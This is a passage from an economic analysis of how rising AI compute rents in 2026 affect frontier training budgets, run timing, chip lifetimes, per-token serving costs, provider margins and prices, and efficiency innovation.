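A developer with a large budget can pay the higher price for a single training run. The extra $560 million in the example is about 1 percent of the $50 billion that OpenAI committed to spend on compute in 2026. But higher rents also raise the cost of the rest of its research and of serving users. If OpenAI paid market rents for everything, a 40 percent rise would add $20 billion to the cost of the same compute.

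Developers can also protect the final run by cutting experiments. Suppose the final run takes 10 percent of a fixed research budget, roughly OpenAI's share in 2024. If prices rise 40 percent and the developer cuts everything equally, the final run and the experiments each lose 29 percent of their compute. If the developer keeps the final run at full size, the experiments lose 32 percent. Because the difference is only three percentage points, a developer would probably protect the final run. At MiniMax's share of 22.6 percent, keeping the final run at full size would cut the experiments' compute by 37 percent.

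A developer that does few experiments has less room to adjust. At the low end of the 2024 study's assumptions for experiments, the final run takes 83 percent of the research budget. If prices then rise 40 percent, the run alone costs more than the original budget, and the developer has to shrink or postpone it.

Moving chips from serving customers to training is often more expensive than renting more chips. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic had $4.5 billion of revenue and about $2.7 billion of inference costs in 2025. At that ratio, a GPU that costs $2.00 an hour to run brings in $3.33 an hour from customers, so renting another GPU at $2.80 an hour would cost less than losing that revenue. If no GPUs are available to rent, the developer may have to take them from serving.

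Some of the chips that serve customers are idle when fewer customers are awake. Axios reported, citing a person familiar with the matter, that Anthropic schedules training around peak hours to reduce its costs. Training during quiet hours sacrifices almost no revenue, but it works better for experiments than for a large run that needs the same chips continuously for months.

Finally, the developer can postpone the run until its budget has grown. If spending on frontier training grows by a factor of 3.5 a year, it rises 40 percent in a little over three months. The developer can then afford the full run, provided rents haven't risen further.

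### Owned chips and long contracts

Chips a developer already owns, or rents at a fixed rate, don't cost it more when market prices rise. Its total compute bill therefore rises by the percentage increase in market prices times the share of the bill that is for compute bought at those prices.

According to Epoch AI, Anthropic's bill for computing and infrastructure came to almost $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, and about half of that went to short-term commitments. If the price of those commitments follows market rents, a further 40 percent rise in rents would increase Anthropic's total spending by about 20 percent.

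Anthropic is also signing much longer contracts. Forlini reports that the company's prospectus lists $417 billion of commitments that start in 2026 or 2027 and last between one and 20 years. Under a program called Anthropic Direct, Anthropic will lease compute for five years from data centers that partners supply and run, at a total cost of $125.2 billion before interest.

A long contract can protect a buyer from price increases for much less time than its term suggests. According to SpaceX's prospectus, quoted in Willison (2026), Anthropic agreed in May 2026 to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, but either company can end the agreements with 90 days' notice. If market rents rise far above the agreed rate, SpaceX can cancel or threaten to cancel, so Anthropic can count on the rate for only about three months.

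Firm commitments carry the opposite risk. In *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, Kahn (2026) points out that Anthropic's customers can leave at any time, while its compute bills continue. If demand slows, the commitments would reduce its profit margins. A developer that signs a five-year contract at $2.80 must keep paying that rate even if market rents fall back to $2.00.

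Using several kinds of chip offers some protection too. Anthropic has spent years building software that assigns its work to Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD chips, according to Forlini. When one kind becomes expensive, the company can move some work to another. This helps less in a general shortage, because all these chips require much of the same memory and factory capacity.

Even a fully protected developer faces a higher opportunity cost, the value of the best alternative use of its chips. Suppose it owns enough GPUs for the 10^27 FLOP run, and each costs it $2.00 an hour. If the market rent is $2.80, it could earn $1.9 billion by renting them out for the hours the run would take. Training is worthwhile only if the developer values the new model at more than that. SpaceX faced this choice in 2026, when it rented out Colossus 1 while training its Grok 5 model at Colossus 2.

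Chips have an opportunity cost even when a lease forbids the developer from renting them to others, because the developer could use them to serve its own customers.

Cost estimates based on purchase prices can miss this. Cottier and colleagues assume that hardware loses 28 percent of its value each year, and they count the value lost during a training run as its hardware cost. In a shortage, used chips may lose almost no value. The method would then make the hardware look nearly free just when others would pay the most to use it. They recommend the method for frontier models because estimates from cloud prices were about twice as high. But during a price shock, market rents are a better measure of what the developer gives up.

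### When it pays to wait for better chips

Chips usually improve over time, so a developer can sometimes finish a job sooner by waiting to start it. In *The Effects of Moore's Law and Slacking on Large Computations* (1999), Gottbrath, Bailin and colleagues worked out when waiting saves time. They assumed that the computing power a fixed budget can buy doubles at a steady rate.

Suppose a job would take N months on today's machines, and the speed that the budget can buy doubles every d months. If the developer waits s months before buying its machines, it finishes after:

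finishing time = s + N × 2^(−s/d)

The first month of waiting adds a month and shortens the job by about N × ln 2 ÷ d months. Waiting therefore pays only if N × ln 2 ÷ d is greater than 1, or:

N > d ÷ ln 2

With the 18-month doubling time in the 1999 paper, the threshold is 26 months. With the 1.7-year doubling time that Epoch AI measured for recent AI chips, it is about 2.5 years. A developer with a longer job finishes soonest by waiting until new machines could do it in the threshold time. With an 18-month doubling time, for example, a developer with a 41-month job would wait a year. The job would then take 26 months and end about three months earlier than if it had started at once.

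Frontier training runs are far below the threshold, so a developer that wants its model as soon as possible shouldn't wait for ordinary hardware progress. If a run would take 96 days today, waiting 30 days for chips to improve at the usual rate would shorten it by about three days, and the developer would finish almost four weeks later.

The rule also depends on progress continuing. *Simulations* (2012) restates it for scientific computing and warns that Moore's law is an extrapolation that will eventually fail. If performance per dollar stops improving, no job is long enough to justify waiting.

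### The longest run worth starting

Some developers have a release date in mind and want the largest possible run by then. Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022), in *The longest training run*, analyzed this case. If a developer buys its chips at time S for a deadline T, each dollar buys this much compute by the deadline:

compute per dollar = H × e^(gS) × (T − S)

A developer who buys chips later gets more performance for the money but has less time to use them. The gain and the loss balance when the run lasts 1 ÷ g years, where g is the yearly growth rate of chip price-performance, compounded continuously. Epoch AI had measured a hardware trend up to 2021 that puts g at 0.281, so on that trend no run should last longer than about 3.6 years.

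Training methods also improve, and a developer usually has to choose its methods before the run begins. This gives it another reason to start late. Epoch AI later updated the calculation, with hardware price-performance growing by a factor of 1.35 a year and algorithms by a factor of 3:

1 ÷ (ln 1.35 + ln 3) ≈ 0.71 years, or 8.6 months

The 90 percent interval for the longest useful training run is 6.1 to 14.2 months. Frontier runs had been getting about 1.4 times longer each year since 2020, so Epoch AI expected them to reach the limit around 2027. Longer runs had provided about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018. Once developers can't usefully extend their runs, they will need more chips to keep training compute growing at the same rate, so chip prices will matter more.

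A price shock makes longer training runs worthwhile. If the compute a dollar buys stops growing while algorithms improve as before, the longest worthwhile run grows from 8.6 to 10.9 months. If the compute a dollar buys falls by 20 percent a year, the longest worthwhile run grows to almost 14 months. Developers then have a reason to start sooner and train for longer on fewer chips.

But past developers didn't follow this model closely. *Empirical evidence against the longest training run* tested it on 95 training runs. On average, the GPUs had been out for 2.54 years and offered about half the performance per dollar of the best ones available. Larger runs used similarly old hardware. The longest run took six months, which is within most of the limits Sevilla and colleagues calculated.

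Developers that used old GPUs may still have chosen well. The test charged each run the full purchase price of its GPUs, but a developer that already owned them didn't need to buy new ones. New generations of chips also arrive one or two years apart, so waiting a month or two usually brings no improvement.

An Epoch AI researcher replied that developers mostly compare the improvement they see during training with the attention and market share they would lose by releasing later. He still expected the practical upper limit for a training run to be about a year. The formula is therefore more useful for judging how long a run could reasonably last than for predicting how long it will last.

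Renting also changes the calculation, because 600,000 GPUs for 48 days cost the same as 300,000 for 96 days at a given rent. Sevilla and colleagues note that a renter has a strong incentive to wait for lower prices and then train quickly on many more chips. This is hard in a shortage. Finishing the 10^27 FLOP run in 30 days would take about 960,000 H100s, equal to more than half of OpenAI's total compute at the end of 2025.

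### If prices are about to rise

For a renter, the decision depends on whether waiting saves more rent than the delay costs. Suppose the rent is now $2.80, so the run costs $1.94 billion if it starts today. The benefit of waiting six months depends on what happens to rents:

| Rent for the same computation in six months | Cost of the run | Saving per month of waiting |
|---|---|---|
| Falls to $2.00 | $1.39 billion | $93 million |
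| Falls at the usual rate, to $2.29 | $1.59 billion | $59 million |
| Stays at $2.80 | $1.94 billion | None |
| Rises to $3.36 | $2.33 billion | Extra cost of $65 million |

Even the largest saving is small relative to a leading developer's revenue. Anthropic's revenue was $11.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026, or $3.9 billion a month. If each month of delay in a release cost the company more than 2.4 percent of its monthly revenue, waiting would lose money even if rents were certain to fall to $2.00.

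OpenAI's choices for GPT-5 are consistent with this. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* argues that more training would have taken more time and compute, and that OpenAI probably decided against it because of market pressure. A university group has no such revenue to lose, so it has much more reason to wait for prices to fall.

Developers usually have a reason to postpone training because they expect compute rents to fall. When they expect rents to rise, waiting would delay the run and increase its cost, so they have a reason to start early.

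Renting chips long before a training run makes sense only if they can do other useful work in the meantime. Suppose a developer plans to start a run in six months and expects the rent to rise from $2.80 to $3.36 per GPU-hour by then. Renting 300,000 GPUs now and leaving them idle until the run starts would cost $3.7 billion, nearly ten times the $390 million it would save on the run.

A developer can avoid paying for idle chips by signing a contract that starts later. Anthropic has committed $125 billion to $150 billion to capacity that starts between 2028 and 2031, according to Forlini. Such contracts can secure chips years ahead, but they protect against higher prices only if they fix the rent. They also leave fewer chips for developers that wait, so if developers expect a shortage and sign early, prices can rise before the shortage begins.

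### How long old GPUs stay in use

When new chips are expensive, owners have a reason to keep old ones running as long as rental income covers power, maintenance and space. Epoch AI puts the operating costs of a one-gigawatt data center at $0.9 billion a year. If the data center holds about 480,000 of Nvidia's GB300s, those costs come to 21 cents per GPU-hour.

An H100 uses less power than a GB300, so it probably costs no more to run. In March 2026 an H100 rented for $2.35 an hour on a one-year contract. That rent would have to fall by about 90 percent before the owner saved money by switching the chip off.

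Owners usually retire chips earlier than that because newer ones make better use of the same power and space. This reason was weaker than usual in late 2026. On indices of completed rentals, an H100 rented for $2.74 an hour in mid-October and a B200 for $8.92 in early December. The B200 therefore cost more than three times as much, although its peak speed is only about 2.3 times as high. The dates are seven weeks apart, but H100 rents would have had to rise by more than 40 percent in that time for the two chips to cost the same relative to peak speed. The older chip was probably the cheaper choice for work that doesn't need the newer chip's larger memory.

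Computing equipment that lasts longer costs its owner much less per year. Epoch AI estimates that a one-gigawatt data center costs about $13 billion a year if its computing equipment lasts three years, but $7 billion if it lasts seven. A longer life can also cancel out a price rise. In the earlier loan example, a GPU that costs 30 percent more but works for six years instead of four costs $1.90 an hour, less than the original $2.00.

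The owner saves this money only if somebody still wants the old chip in its fifth and sixth years. At the 28 percent yearly loss that Cottier and colleagues assumed, a three-year-old GPU would keep 38 percent of its original value. Sellers were asking twice that for refurbished H100s, 76 percent of the new price, though the gap may close when supply recovers.

Old GPUs are less suitable for the largest final runs, which benefit from newer chips' larger memory and faster connections. Developers can use them for smaller experiments, generating synthetic training data and serving users. An old GPU that does this work frees a newer one for training, so keeping it increases the compute available for the next model even if that model never runs on it.

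## What a price change does to the cost of serving models

After training a model, a developer pays for compute every time somebody uses it. The cost per token is a GPU's hourly rent divided by the number of tokens the GPU produces in an hour. That number depends so heavily on prompt length and on how many users share the chips that the same rent can work out to 33 cents or $13 per million tokens.

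### Reading the prompt and writing the answer

A language model handles a request in two stages. In the first, called prefill, it processes all the tokens of the prompt at once and stores intermediate results for each of them in memory. With these stored results, called the KV cache (for "keys and values"), the model doesn't have to process the prompt again for every token of its answer. In the second stage, called decode, the model writes the answer one token at a time.

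Epoch AI calculated how long both stages take for Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Moonshot. In the calculation, the model runs on Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, a rack of 72 connected Blackwell GPUs. Kimi has a trillion parameters, which take up 500 gigabytes, but it uses only 32 billion of them for each token.

Suppose a user sends a prompt of 8,000 tokens and gets an answer of 1,000. Each of the 32 billion parameters in use requires one multiplication and one addition per token, so reading the prompt takes about 5 × 10^14 operations (2 × 32 billion × 8,000). The rack can perform 7.2 × 10^17 operations a second, so the operations take 0.7 milliseconds. Attention, the step that relates each token to the earlier ones, brings the total to about 1 millisecond.

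Writing the answer (decode) takes far longer than reading the prompt (prefill). For each new token, the rack has to move the parameters from its high-bandwidth memory to its processors. For a single user, it could skip the parameters Kimi doesn't need, but with a hundred or more users it needs nearly all of them. Moving 500 gigabytes at 576 terabytes a second takes 0.87 milliseconds, or 0.87 seconds for a 1,000-token answer. The arithmetic for one user's answer takes less than a millisecond, so the arithmetic circuits would be idle almost all the time. The limit on decode is therefore memory bandwidth, rather than arithmetic speed as in prefill.

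### Why sharing a rack lowers the cost

The rack needs to move the parameters only once to produce the next token for everybody it is serving. Engineers call this batching. Each additional user adds about 1.5 milliseconds of arithmetic for the prompt and answer together, and about 0.5 milliseconds for reading that user's KV cache. The rack can also read some users' prompts while it writes other users' answers, so the slower of the two kinds of work determines how long a batch of B users takes:

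batch time in milliseconds = the larger of 1.5 × B and 869 + 0.5 × B

At $6.50 per GPU-hour, the rack rents for $468 an hour, or 13 cents a second. At ideal speeds, the formula gives these costs:

| Users at once | Batch time | Output tokens per second | Cost per million output tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.92 seconds | 109,000 | $1.19 |
| 400 | 1.07 seconds | 374,000 | $0.35 |
| 870 | 1.31 seconds | 667,000 | $0.20 |
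| 1,500 | 2.25 seconds | 667,000 | $0.20 |

Going from 100 to 870 users makes each batch take 42 percent longer but produces almost nine times as many tokens. Beyond 870 users, arithmetic speed becomes the limit, and adding users only makes everyone wait longer. A provider with few customers therefore has a much higher cost per token than a popular one that pays the same rent.

Most large providers probably also use speculative decoding, in which a small, fast model predicts the next few tokens and the large model checks them all in one pass. If the predictions are right, the rack moves the parameters once instead of several times. Epoch AI estimates that this raises total output by a factor of 1.6 to 2 when memory bandwidth is the limit. It doesn't help once arithmetic is the limit, so it mainly lets a rack reach full output with fewer simultaneous users.

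### The cost of a million tokens

Real racks are slower than these ideal figures. To measure the gap, Epoch AI compared its calculation with 111 test runs from InferenceX, which SemiAnalysis' *About InferenceX* describes as a vendor-neutral benchmark of AI chips and the software that runs models on them. The runs used Kimi K2.5, which appears to have the same design as K2.6. The calculation matched the runs best when it assumed that the chips reached 65 percent of their peak arithmetic speed and 30 percent of their peak memory bandwidth, with a fixed delay of 5 milliseconds per token.

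With these corrections, the estimate for a GB200 rack falls from more than 600,000 output tokens a second to 400,000. The cost is then:

cost per million output tokens = 72 × rent per GPU-hour ÷ (3,600 × 0.4)

A million output tokens cost about $0.33 at a rent of $6.50 per GPU-hour and $0.50 at $10, including the cost of processing the prompts. Both rents are within the range that Blackwell chips rented for in late 2026.

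The figure of 400,000 tokens a second is an extrapolation, because the largest test runs used far fewer than 72 GPUs. Before the correction, Epoch AI's calculation overestimated the speed of the test runs by a factor of five on average, although the error was smaller for the fastest runs. If a rack produces only 200,000 tokens a second, the cost per token doubles. But the rise in rent from $6.50 to $10 still makes tokens 54 percent more expensive, because the cost per token is proportional to the rent.

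Moonshot's list price for Kimi K2.6 was $4.00 per million output tokens, 12 times the calculated cost of $0.33, and customers also pay for their prompts. Epoch AI nevertheless guesses that Moonshot sells the model at close to cost. That could be true if many requests are much longer than 8,000 tokens, if Moonshot uses less efficient chips, or if its chips are often idle. The calculated cost is a lower limit because it assumes a full rack around the clock.

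### Long prompts

Epoch AI repeated the calculation for longer prompts and for all the GB200s and GB300s sold by the end of 2025, which had about 40 percent of the world's AI computing power. Scaling the $0.33 and $0.50 by the fall in output gives these costs:

| Prompt and answer, in tokens | Output of all these chips, tokens per second | Cost per million at $6.50 | Cost per million at $10 |
|---|---|---|---|
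| 8,000 and 1,000 | 20 billion | $0.33 | $0.50 |
| 25,000 and 1,000 | 6 billion | $1.08 | $1.67 |
| 128,000 and 1,000 | 0.5 billion | $13 | $20 |

Long prompts are expensive in both stages. The arithmetic for attention grows with the square of the prompt's length. The KV cache also grows, from about 0.28 gigabytes per user in the short example to about 4 gigabytes with 128,000 tokens, and the rack has to read the whole cache for every token it generates.

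The shortest requests in the table resemble ordinary chat, and the longer ones resemble the work of coding agents, which keep files and earlier steps in the prompt. At $6.50 per GPU-hour, a request with a 128,000-token prompt costs 1.3 cents. An agent that makes 200 such requests per task uses $2.60 of compute, or $4.00 if the rent rises to $10 per GPU-hour. The same increase raises the cost of a chat user's 9,000-token exchange only from 0.03 to 0.05 cents.

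The factor of 40 between the shortest and longest requests is probably too high for agents. Epoch AI treated every request as new, but an agent usually sends the same prompt again with a little added, and the provider can reuse the KV cache from the last step. *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) introduced SemiAnalysis' coding-agent benchmark, which has a reuse rate above 95 percent. At 95 percent, a rack processes only about 6,400 new tokens of a 128,000-token prompt. It still has to read the full cache while generating output, so long prompts remain much more expensive than short ones.

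Agents may eventually run on cheaper hardware. Stratechery's *The Inference Shift* (2026) argues that speed matters little when no person is waiting for the answer, so a provider could run overnight jobs on slower chips with cheaper memory. Providers could then switch to those chips when the rent on the best GPUs rises. But ordinary memory was also scarce and expensive in 2026, so switching would not have saved them much that year.

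### How much of the increase customers pay

Suppose a provider sells tokens for $1.00 that cost 20 cents to produce. Its gross margin, the share of revenue left after the cost of serving customers, is 80 percent. If the price of compute doubles, the provider still keeps 60 cents and can leave its prices unchanged. A provider with a gross margin of 20 percent spends 80 cents for each dollar of sales. After the price of compute doubles, it spends $1.60, so it has to raise prices, serve less or lose money on every sale.

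If compute is the only cost of serving, a provider breaks even when the price of compute has risen by a factor of 1 ÷ (1 − margin). That factor is 5 at an 80 percent margin and only 1.25 at 20 percent.

| Gross margin before | After compute rises 40 percent | After compute doubles | Price increase that offsets the 40 percent rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 72% | 60% | 8% |
| 50% | 30% | 0% | 20% |
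| 40% | 16% | −20% | 24% |
| 20% | −12% | −60% | 32% |

Epoch AI guesses that OpenAI's GPT models have a gross margin of about 50 percent. Anthropic's revenue and inference costs for 2025 imply about 40 percent. Both companies could therefore absorb a 40 percent rise in compute prices for a while, but not a doubling. Long contracts at fixed rents reduce the impact, but the current market rent still matters when a provider decides whether to take on customers who need additional chips.

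Whether a provider can charge more depends on competition. Many companies can host the same open-weight model. If they all earn thin margins and pay the market rent for compute, they all have to raise prices when rents rise, and customers pay nearly the whole increase. A developer with its own model and a wide margin can either raise its prices or accept a smaller profit to take customers from a rival.

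### What providers did in 2026

In early 2026, when demand jumped, Anthropic mostly rationed its products instead of raising prices. Alderson, a blogger who uses AI coding tools daily, described the measures in March. The company lowered the default effort of its Opus 4.6 model to medium, so it used fewer tokens per request unless the user chose a higher setting. It also switched off prompt suggestions and temporarily removed three older models from its coding tool, Claude Code. Removing old models saves compute because each model needs its own parameters in memory and its own batch of users, and two half-empty batches cost nearly twice as much to run as one full batch.

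Service also became less reliable. Anthropic's status page showed its chat website working 98.92 percent of the time over 30 days, with almost eight hours of problems. Its API, through which other companies' software uses its models, had about five hours. Alderson acknowledges that some of this may have come from a sudden influx of customers from ChatGPT rather than a lasting shortage. But Alibaba Cloud's service was also slow. It delivered its flagship model to customers of the marketplace OpenRouter at 6 tokens per second, while Epoch AI considers about 35 the minimum that feels acceptable.

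Anthropic also reduced subscribers' quotas at peak hours and encouraged them to work at other times. Subscription prices have mostly stayed the same across the industry, although providers have added more expensive tiers, such as OpenAI's $200 plan alongside its $20 one. If a provider cuts the usage limit on a $20 plan by a quarter, its customers pay 33 percent more per token, but the list price stays the same. Anthropic said that the Colossus 1 data center, which it rented from SpaceX in May, would directly benefit its Pro and Max subscribers.

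List prices hardly reacted to the shortage. In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) collected 21,024 posted prices and found that the price of a given model fell by only about 7 percent a year between January 2025 and July 2026. Providers rarely change a model's price once it is on sale, so higher costs are more likely to affect the price of the next model.

Zhu therefore also compared models of equal capability, using a scale built from benchmark scores. By this measure, prices per token fell about 40 percent a year over the whole period but did not fall from January to July 2026. Expensive compute may have kept them from falling. However, half of the total decline came in two months of 2025, when several cheap and capable models came out, so prices may have stopped falling only because no such models came out in early 2026.

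Token prices fell in the summer even though compute was still expensive. Roytburg (2026), in *The latest ‘crack in the thesis’ for the trillion-dollar AI boom*, reports Ramp data showing that the average price US businesses paid per million tokens fell 41 percent, from $1.15 in March to $0.68 in early September. OpenAI cut the price of its GPT-5.6 Luna model by 80 percent, and Anthropic announced cuts in August. From the start of August, OpenAI's average price fell 38 percent, to $0.48, and Anthropic's fell 22 percent, to $0.90.

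Customers were also choosing cheaper models. Between early August and September, the most advanced models' share of usage dropped from 53 to 45 percent. Ramp's chief economist said companies had begun to make a mid-tier model the default for employees.

The growing share of agent work probably also lowered the average. Providers charge about a tenth of the normal price for prompt tokens that they can reuse from the KV cache. If the normal price is $3.00 per million tokens and the reused share rises from 80 to 95 percent, the average price of prompt tokens falls by almost half, from $0.84 to $0.44 per million, without any price cut. This makes Ramp's average a poor guide to what a new token costs a customer.

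Even so, OpenAI and Anthropic did cut prices, just before rents on new chips rose steeply. The price war therefore reduced both companies' margins, but if rents stayed high for long, customers would eventually pay more.

### Whether token supply keeps up with demand

Epoch AI's figure of 3.4× for the yearly growth in token supply is the growth in chips' total arithmetic speed. The chips' total memory bandwidth was growing faster, at 4.1× a year, but the slower of the two limits token supply in the long run. Li's newer figure of 4.6× for agent work, from *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, also accounts for how fast chips communicate with each other. Computing power grew only 2.6× over the same year, so each unit of it did about 1.8 times as much agent work as a year earlier.

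Demand is harder to measure. The tenfold yearly growth comes from the number of tokens that Google processes and from an estimate for all providers by the newsletter Exponential View. Epoch AI also worked out what would happen if every software engineer who uses AI daily, roughly 14 million people, used it as heavily as engineers at two large companies:

- Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in a month, or about a million output tokens per person per day. At that rate, the 14 million engineers would need about 200 million output tokens a second.
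- Apple reportedly let some engineers spend $300 a day, which would buy 25 million output tokens from Kimi K2.6. At that rate they would need 4 billion a second.

The Blackwell chips sold by the end of 2025 could produce five times the higher figure with short prompts, but only an eighth of that figure with 128,000-token prompts. So whether there is a shortage depends mostly on how much of the work involves long prompts.

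Epoch AI concluded that a compute crunch was near, or had already begun, but stressed how uncertain the comparison is. Nobody outside the companies knows how large the models behind these tokens are. Price cuts caused part of the growth in use. Better methods reduce demand for large models by letting small ones replace them, but they also make models good enough for new uses.

Another problem with comparing 10 with 3.4 is that the tenfold growth counts tokens providers actually produced, so the industry had enough compute to supply them. Some chips may have been idle before, but the main reason is probably that the average token took less and less compute. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that better methods reduce the compute needed for a given task by a factor of about 3 a year, and 3.4 × 3 is about 10. Supply can just about keep up as long as users are satisfied with last year's capability.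 A shortage develops when they want the newest models and give them longer tasks, as they did in early 2026.

Epoch AI expected a crunch to raise the price of tokens from large models and push everyday users toward smaller ones. Ramp's data support the second prediction, but the first had not come true by September, at least for the average US business.

### The falling price of a given capability

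Gundlach and colleagues calculated the cost of running each model on a benchmark by multiplying the number of tokens it used by the price per token at the time. They then estimated how fast the cost of reaching a given score fell between April 2024 and November 2025, using only models that no earlier model had beaten on both cost and score. On GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions, the cost fell by a factor of 5.3 a year (90 percent interval, 2.4 to 11.5). On a set of competition mathematics problems, it fell by a factor of 11.7 a year (5.3 to 25.9). For software engineering, the estimated factor was 4.7, but the researchers had only 13 data points, and the interval includes no decline.

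*The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026) found that prices fell faster, by a factor of 13 a year since 2023, on five benchmarks covering mathematics, science and games of skill. In the most striking example, OpenAI's o3 scored 75 percent on GPQA Diamond for about 30 cents a question in early 2025. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for 0.04 cents, a 725-fold drop.

The cost of a given AI capability falls more slowly as the capability gets older. Roodman and Bye (2026) report in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* that the cost of reaching a given score falls 75-fold a year at first but only 4.7-fold a year after two years. They suggest that the first company to reach a new level can charge extra until competitors catch up. In a comment on the article, Nils Lehr pointed out that investors have been paying for AI companies' losses,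 so prices may have fallen faster than costs.

Zhu's decline of 40 percent a year is a factor of only 1.7. The main reason for the gap is that Gundlach et al. and Roodman track the cheapest model that reaches a given score, while Zhu's index covers all models on sale, including expensive ones. The index also measures price per token, so it ignores changes in how many tokens a model needs. Zhu could not establish a decline in the price per completed task, but the data included only 14 of the 87 models on the cost frontier that Roodman's group had published.

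Benchmark questions that leak into training data can distort all three estimates. A small, cheap model that was trained on the questions can appear to match an expensive one that wasn't. When Zhu left out six benchmarks with signs of leaks, the yearly decline shrank from about 40 percent to 29 percent.

### What a 40 percent rise in rents undoes

If a provider passes on the full increase in rents, customers pay what they would have paid some months earlier. The number of months is:

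months undone = 12 × ln(1 + price rise) ÷ ln(yearly factor of decline)

| Estimate of the decline | Yearly factor | Months undone by a 40 percent rise |
|---|---|---|
| Roodman | 13 | 1.6 |
| Gundlach and colleagues, high end | 10 | 1.8 |
| Gundlach and colleagues, low end | 5 | 2.5 |
| Gundlach and colleagues, better methods only | 3 | 3.7 |
| Zhu | 1.7 | 7.9 |

If the cost of serving models falls by a factor of 5 to 10 a year, a 40 percent rise undoes about two months of the decline. A provider with a 50 percent gross margin that passes on only its extra cost raises prices by 20 percent, which undoes about one month.

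The 3.7-month estimate is safer for a lasting shock because it excludes the effects of cheaper hardware and shrinking profit margins, which a shortage disrupts. Zhu's rate better suits a company that buys many kinds of models at list price and doesn't switch to the cheapest one.

Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the best available model on these benchmarks rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year over the same period, because the newest models are larger and write much longer chains of reasoning. If the last bit of improvement takes a hundred times as many tokens, the best model's answer costs ten times as much even when the price per token falls by a factor of ten.

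A rise in compute rents adds to the already climbing cost of running models with the newest capabilities. OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task when it ran its o3 model at high effort on the reasoning test ARC-AGI in late 2024. If all of that had gone to compute at market rents, a 40 percent rise would have added about $1,200 per task. Developers run such tests many times while they build a model, so expensive inference can slow development of the next model as well as limit use of the current one.

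## Whether expensive compute leads to more efficient models

When compute prices rise, a developer can pay more, do less, or find ways to get the same result from fewer chips. In 1932 the economist John Hicks argued that when one input becomes more expensive, companies invent ways to use less of it. Economists call this induced innovation. If the effect is strong in AI, efficiency gains will offset part of a price shock. The shock could even speed up AI in the long run, because a better training method still works after chips become cheap again.

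If a developer spends $10 billion a year on compute, a method that cuts its needs by 5 percent saves $500 million a year, or $700 million if prices rise by 40 percent and the developer buys as much as before. But growth in spending increases the value of such a method much more than a price rise does. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* (2026) puts Anthropic's compute spending at $433 million in 2023 and at an annual rate of nearly $40 billion in the third quarter of 2026. The value of a 5 percent saving therefore rose from about $22 million a year to nearly $2 billion. Spending that quadruples every year rises by 40 percent in about three months, so Anthropic would have had a strong reason to look for savings in 2026 even if prices had been stable.

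### Energy prices and patents

The best-measured case of induced innovation comes from energy. *Induced Innovation and Energy Prices* (Popp, 2002) uses US patents from 1970 to 1994, a period that includes both oil crises of the 1970s. For each energy technology, Popp calculated its share of all successful patent applications by American inventors in each year. Using shares controls for changes in how readily companies patent inventions in general. Popp also used citations between patents to estimate how much useful knowledge inventors could build on.

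*Lessons From Patents* (Popp, 2003) found that a 10 percent rise in energy prices led to about 3.4 percent more energy patents in the long run (an elasticity of 0.354), with more than half of the effect coming within five years. Similarly, Ley, Stucki and Woerter found that 10 percent higher energy prices were associated with 3.4 percent more green inventions in 18 OECD countries over 30 years.

Some inventors responded quickly. Americans applied for 10 solar energy patents in 1972 and 218 in 1975. But Popp (1999), in a draft of the same study, suspected that part of this first wave consisted of existing ideas that companies took "off the shelf" once high prices made them worth selling. In most of the technologies, patenting peaked in the late 1970s, although energy prices kept rising until 1981. Popp attributes this to diminishing returns, meaning that the more inventions a field has produced,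 the harder it is to improve on them.

Invention accounted for only about a third of the fall in energy use after a price rise. Companies achieved the rest by substitution, switching to existing equipment and materials. Popp (1998) simulated a 10 percent energy tax and found that substitution saved more energy at first, but invention saved much more in the long run because new knowledge accumulates.

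If AI research responded to prices as energy research did, a lasting 40 percent rise in compute prices would eventually increase work on efficiency by about 13 percent. In Popp's model, the response builds over many years, so the increase would be about 2 percent in the first year and 4 percent in the second. AI researchers can probably change projects faster than the engineers who develop solar panels, so these early figures may be too low. Still, the energy case suggests that over the two years or so that high compute prices are likely to last, most of the savings will come from methods developers already know.

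### Training a smaller model for longer

A developer can choose how to divide compute between training a model and running it. In *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal* (2024), Sardana, Portes and colleagues extended the Chinchilla scaling law to include the compute used to run a model after its release. They concluded that developers who expect heavy use should train a smaller model on more text than is optimal under the original law.

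The formula given earlier for a model's loss shows how this works. These two models have the same predicted loss:

| | Cheapest to train | Half the size |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 117 billion | 58 billion |
| Training tokens | 14 trillion | 34 trillion |
| Training compute | 1.0 × 10^25 FLOP | 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP |
| Compute per token served | 2.3 × 10^11 FLOP | 1.2 × 10^11 FLOP |

The smaller model takes 21 percent more compute to train but half as much to run. Its total compute is lower once customers have used about 18 trillion tokens. A popular model passes that point quickly. Meta's employees alone used 60 trillion tokens in a month.

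However, a general price rise doesn't make the smaller model more attractive. If training and inference both cost 40 percent more, the two models still break even at 18 trillion tokens. If high prices also discourage customers, the developer should expect to serve fewer tokens and choose a slightly larger model. Training smaller models for longer therefore offsets a price shock only for developers that hadn't already accounted for inference costs.

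Developers can also make the opposite trade and use less compute for training and more for inference. Reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before answering, work this way. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that the switch to reasoning was worth a tenfold increase in compute for pretraining, the main stage of training, on general text. This trade is often a poor one, though. Figures collected in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) imply that a model with a tenth of the training compute needs roughly 9 to 90 times as much inference compute to do equally valuable work. Those figures are rough because they combine older studies of different tasks and models.

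### Other known ways to save compute

In distillation, a small model learns to imitate a large one's answers. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 percent of the original BERT model's performance with 3 percent of its training compute, according to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. But someone has to train the large model first, so distillation reduces the compute needed to reproduce existing capabilities without much reducing the compute needed for the next advance.

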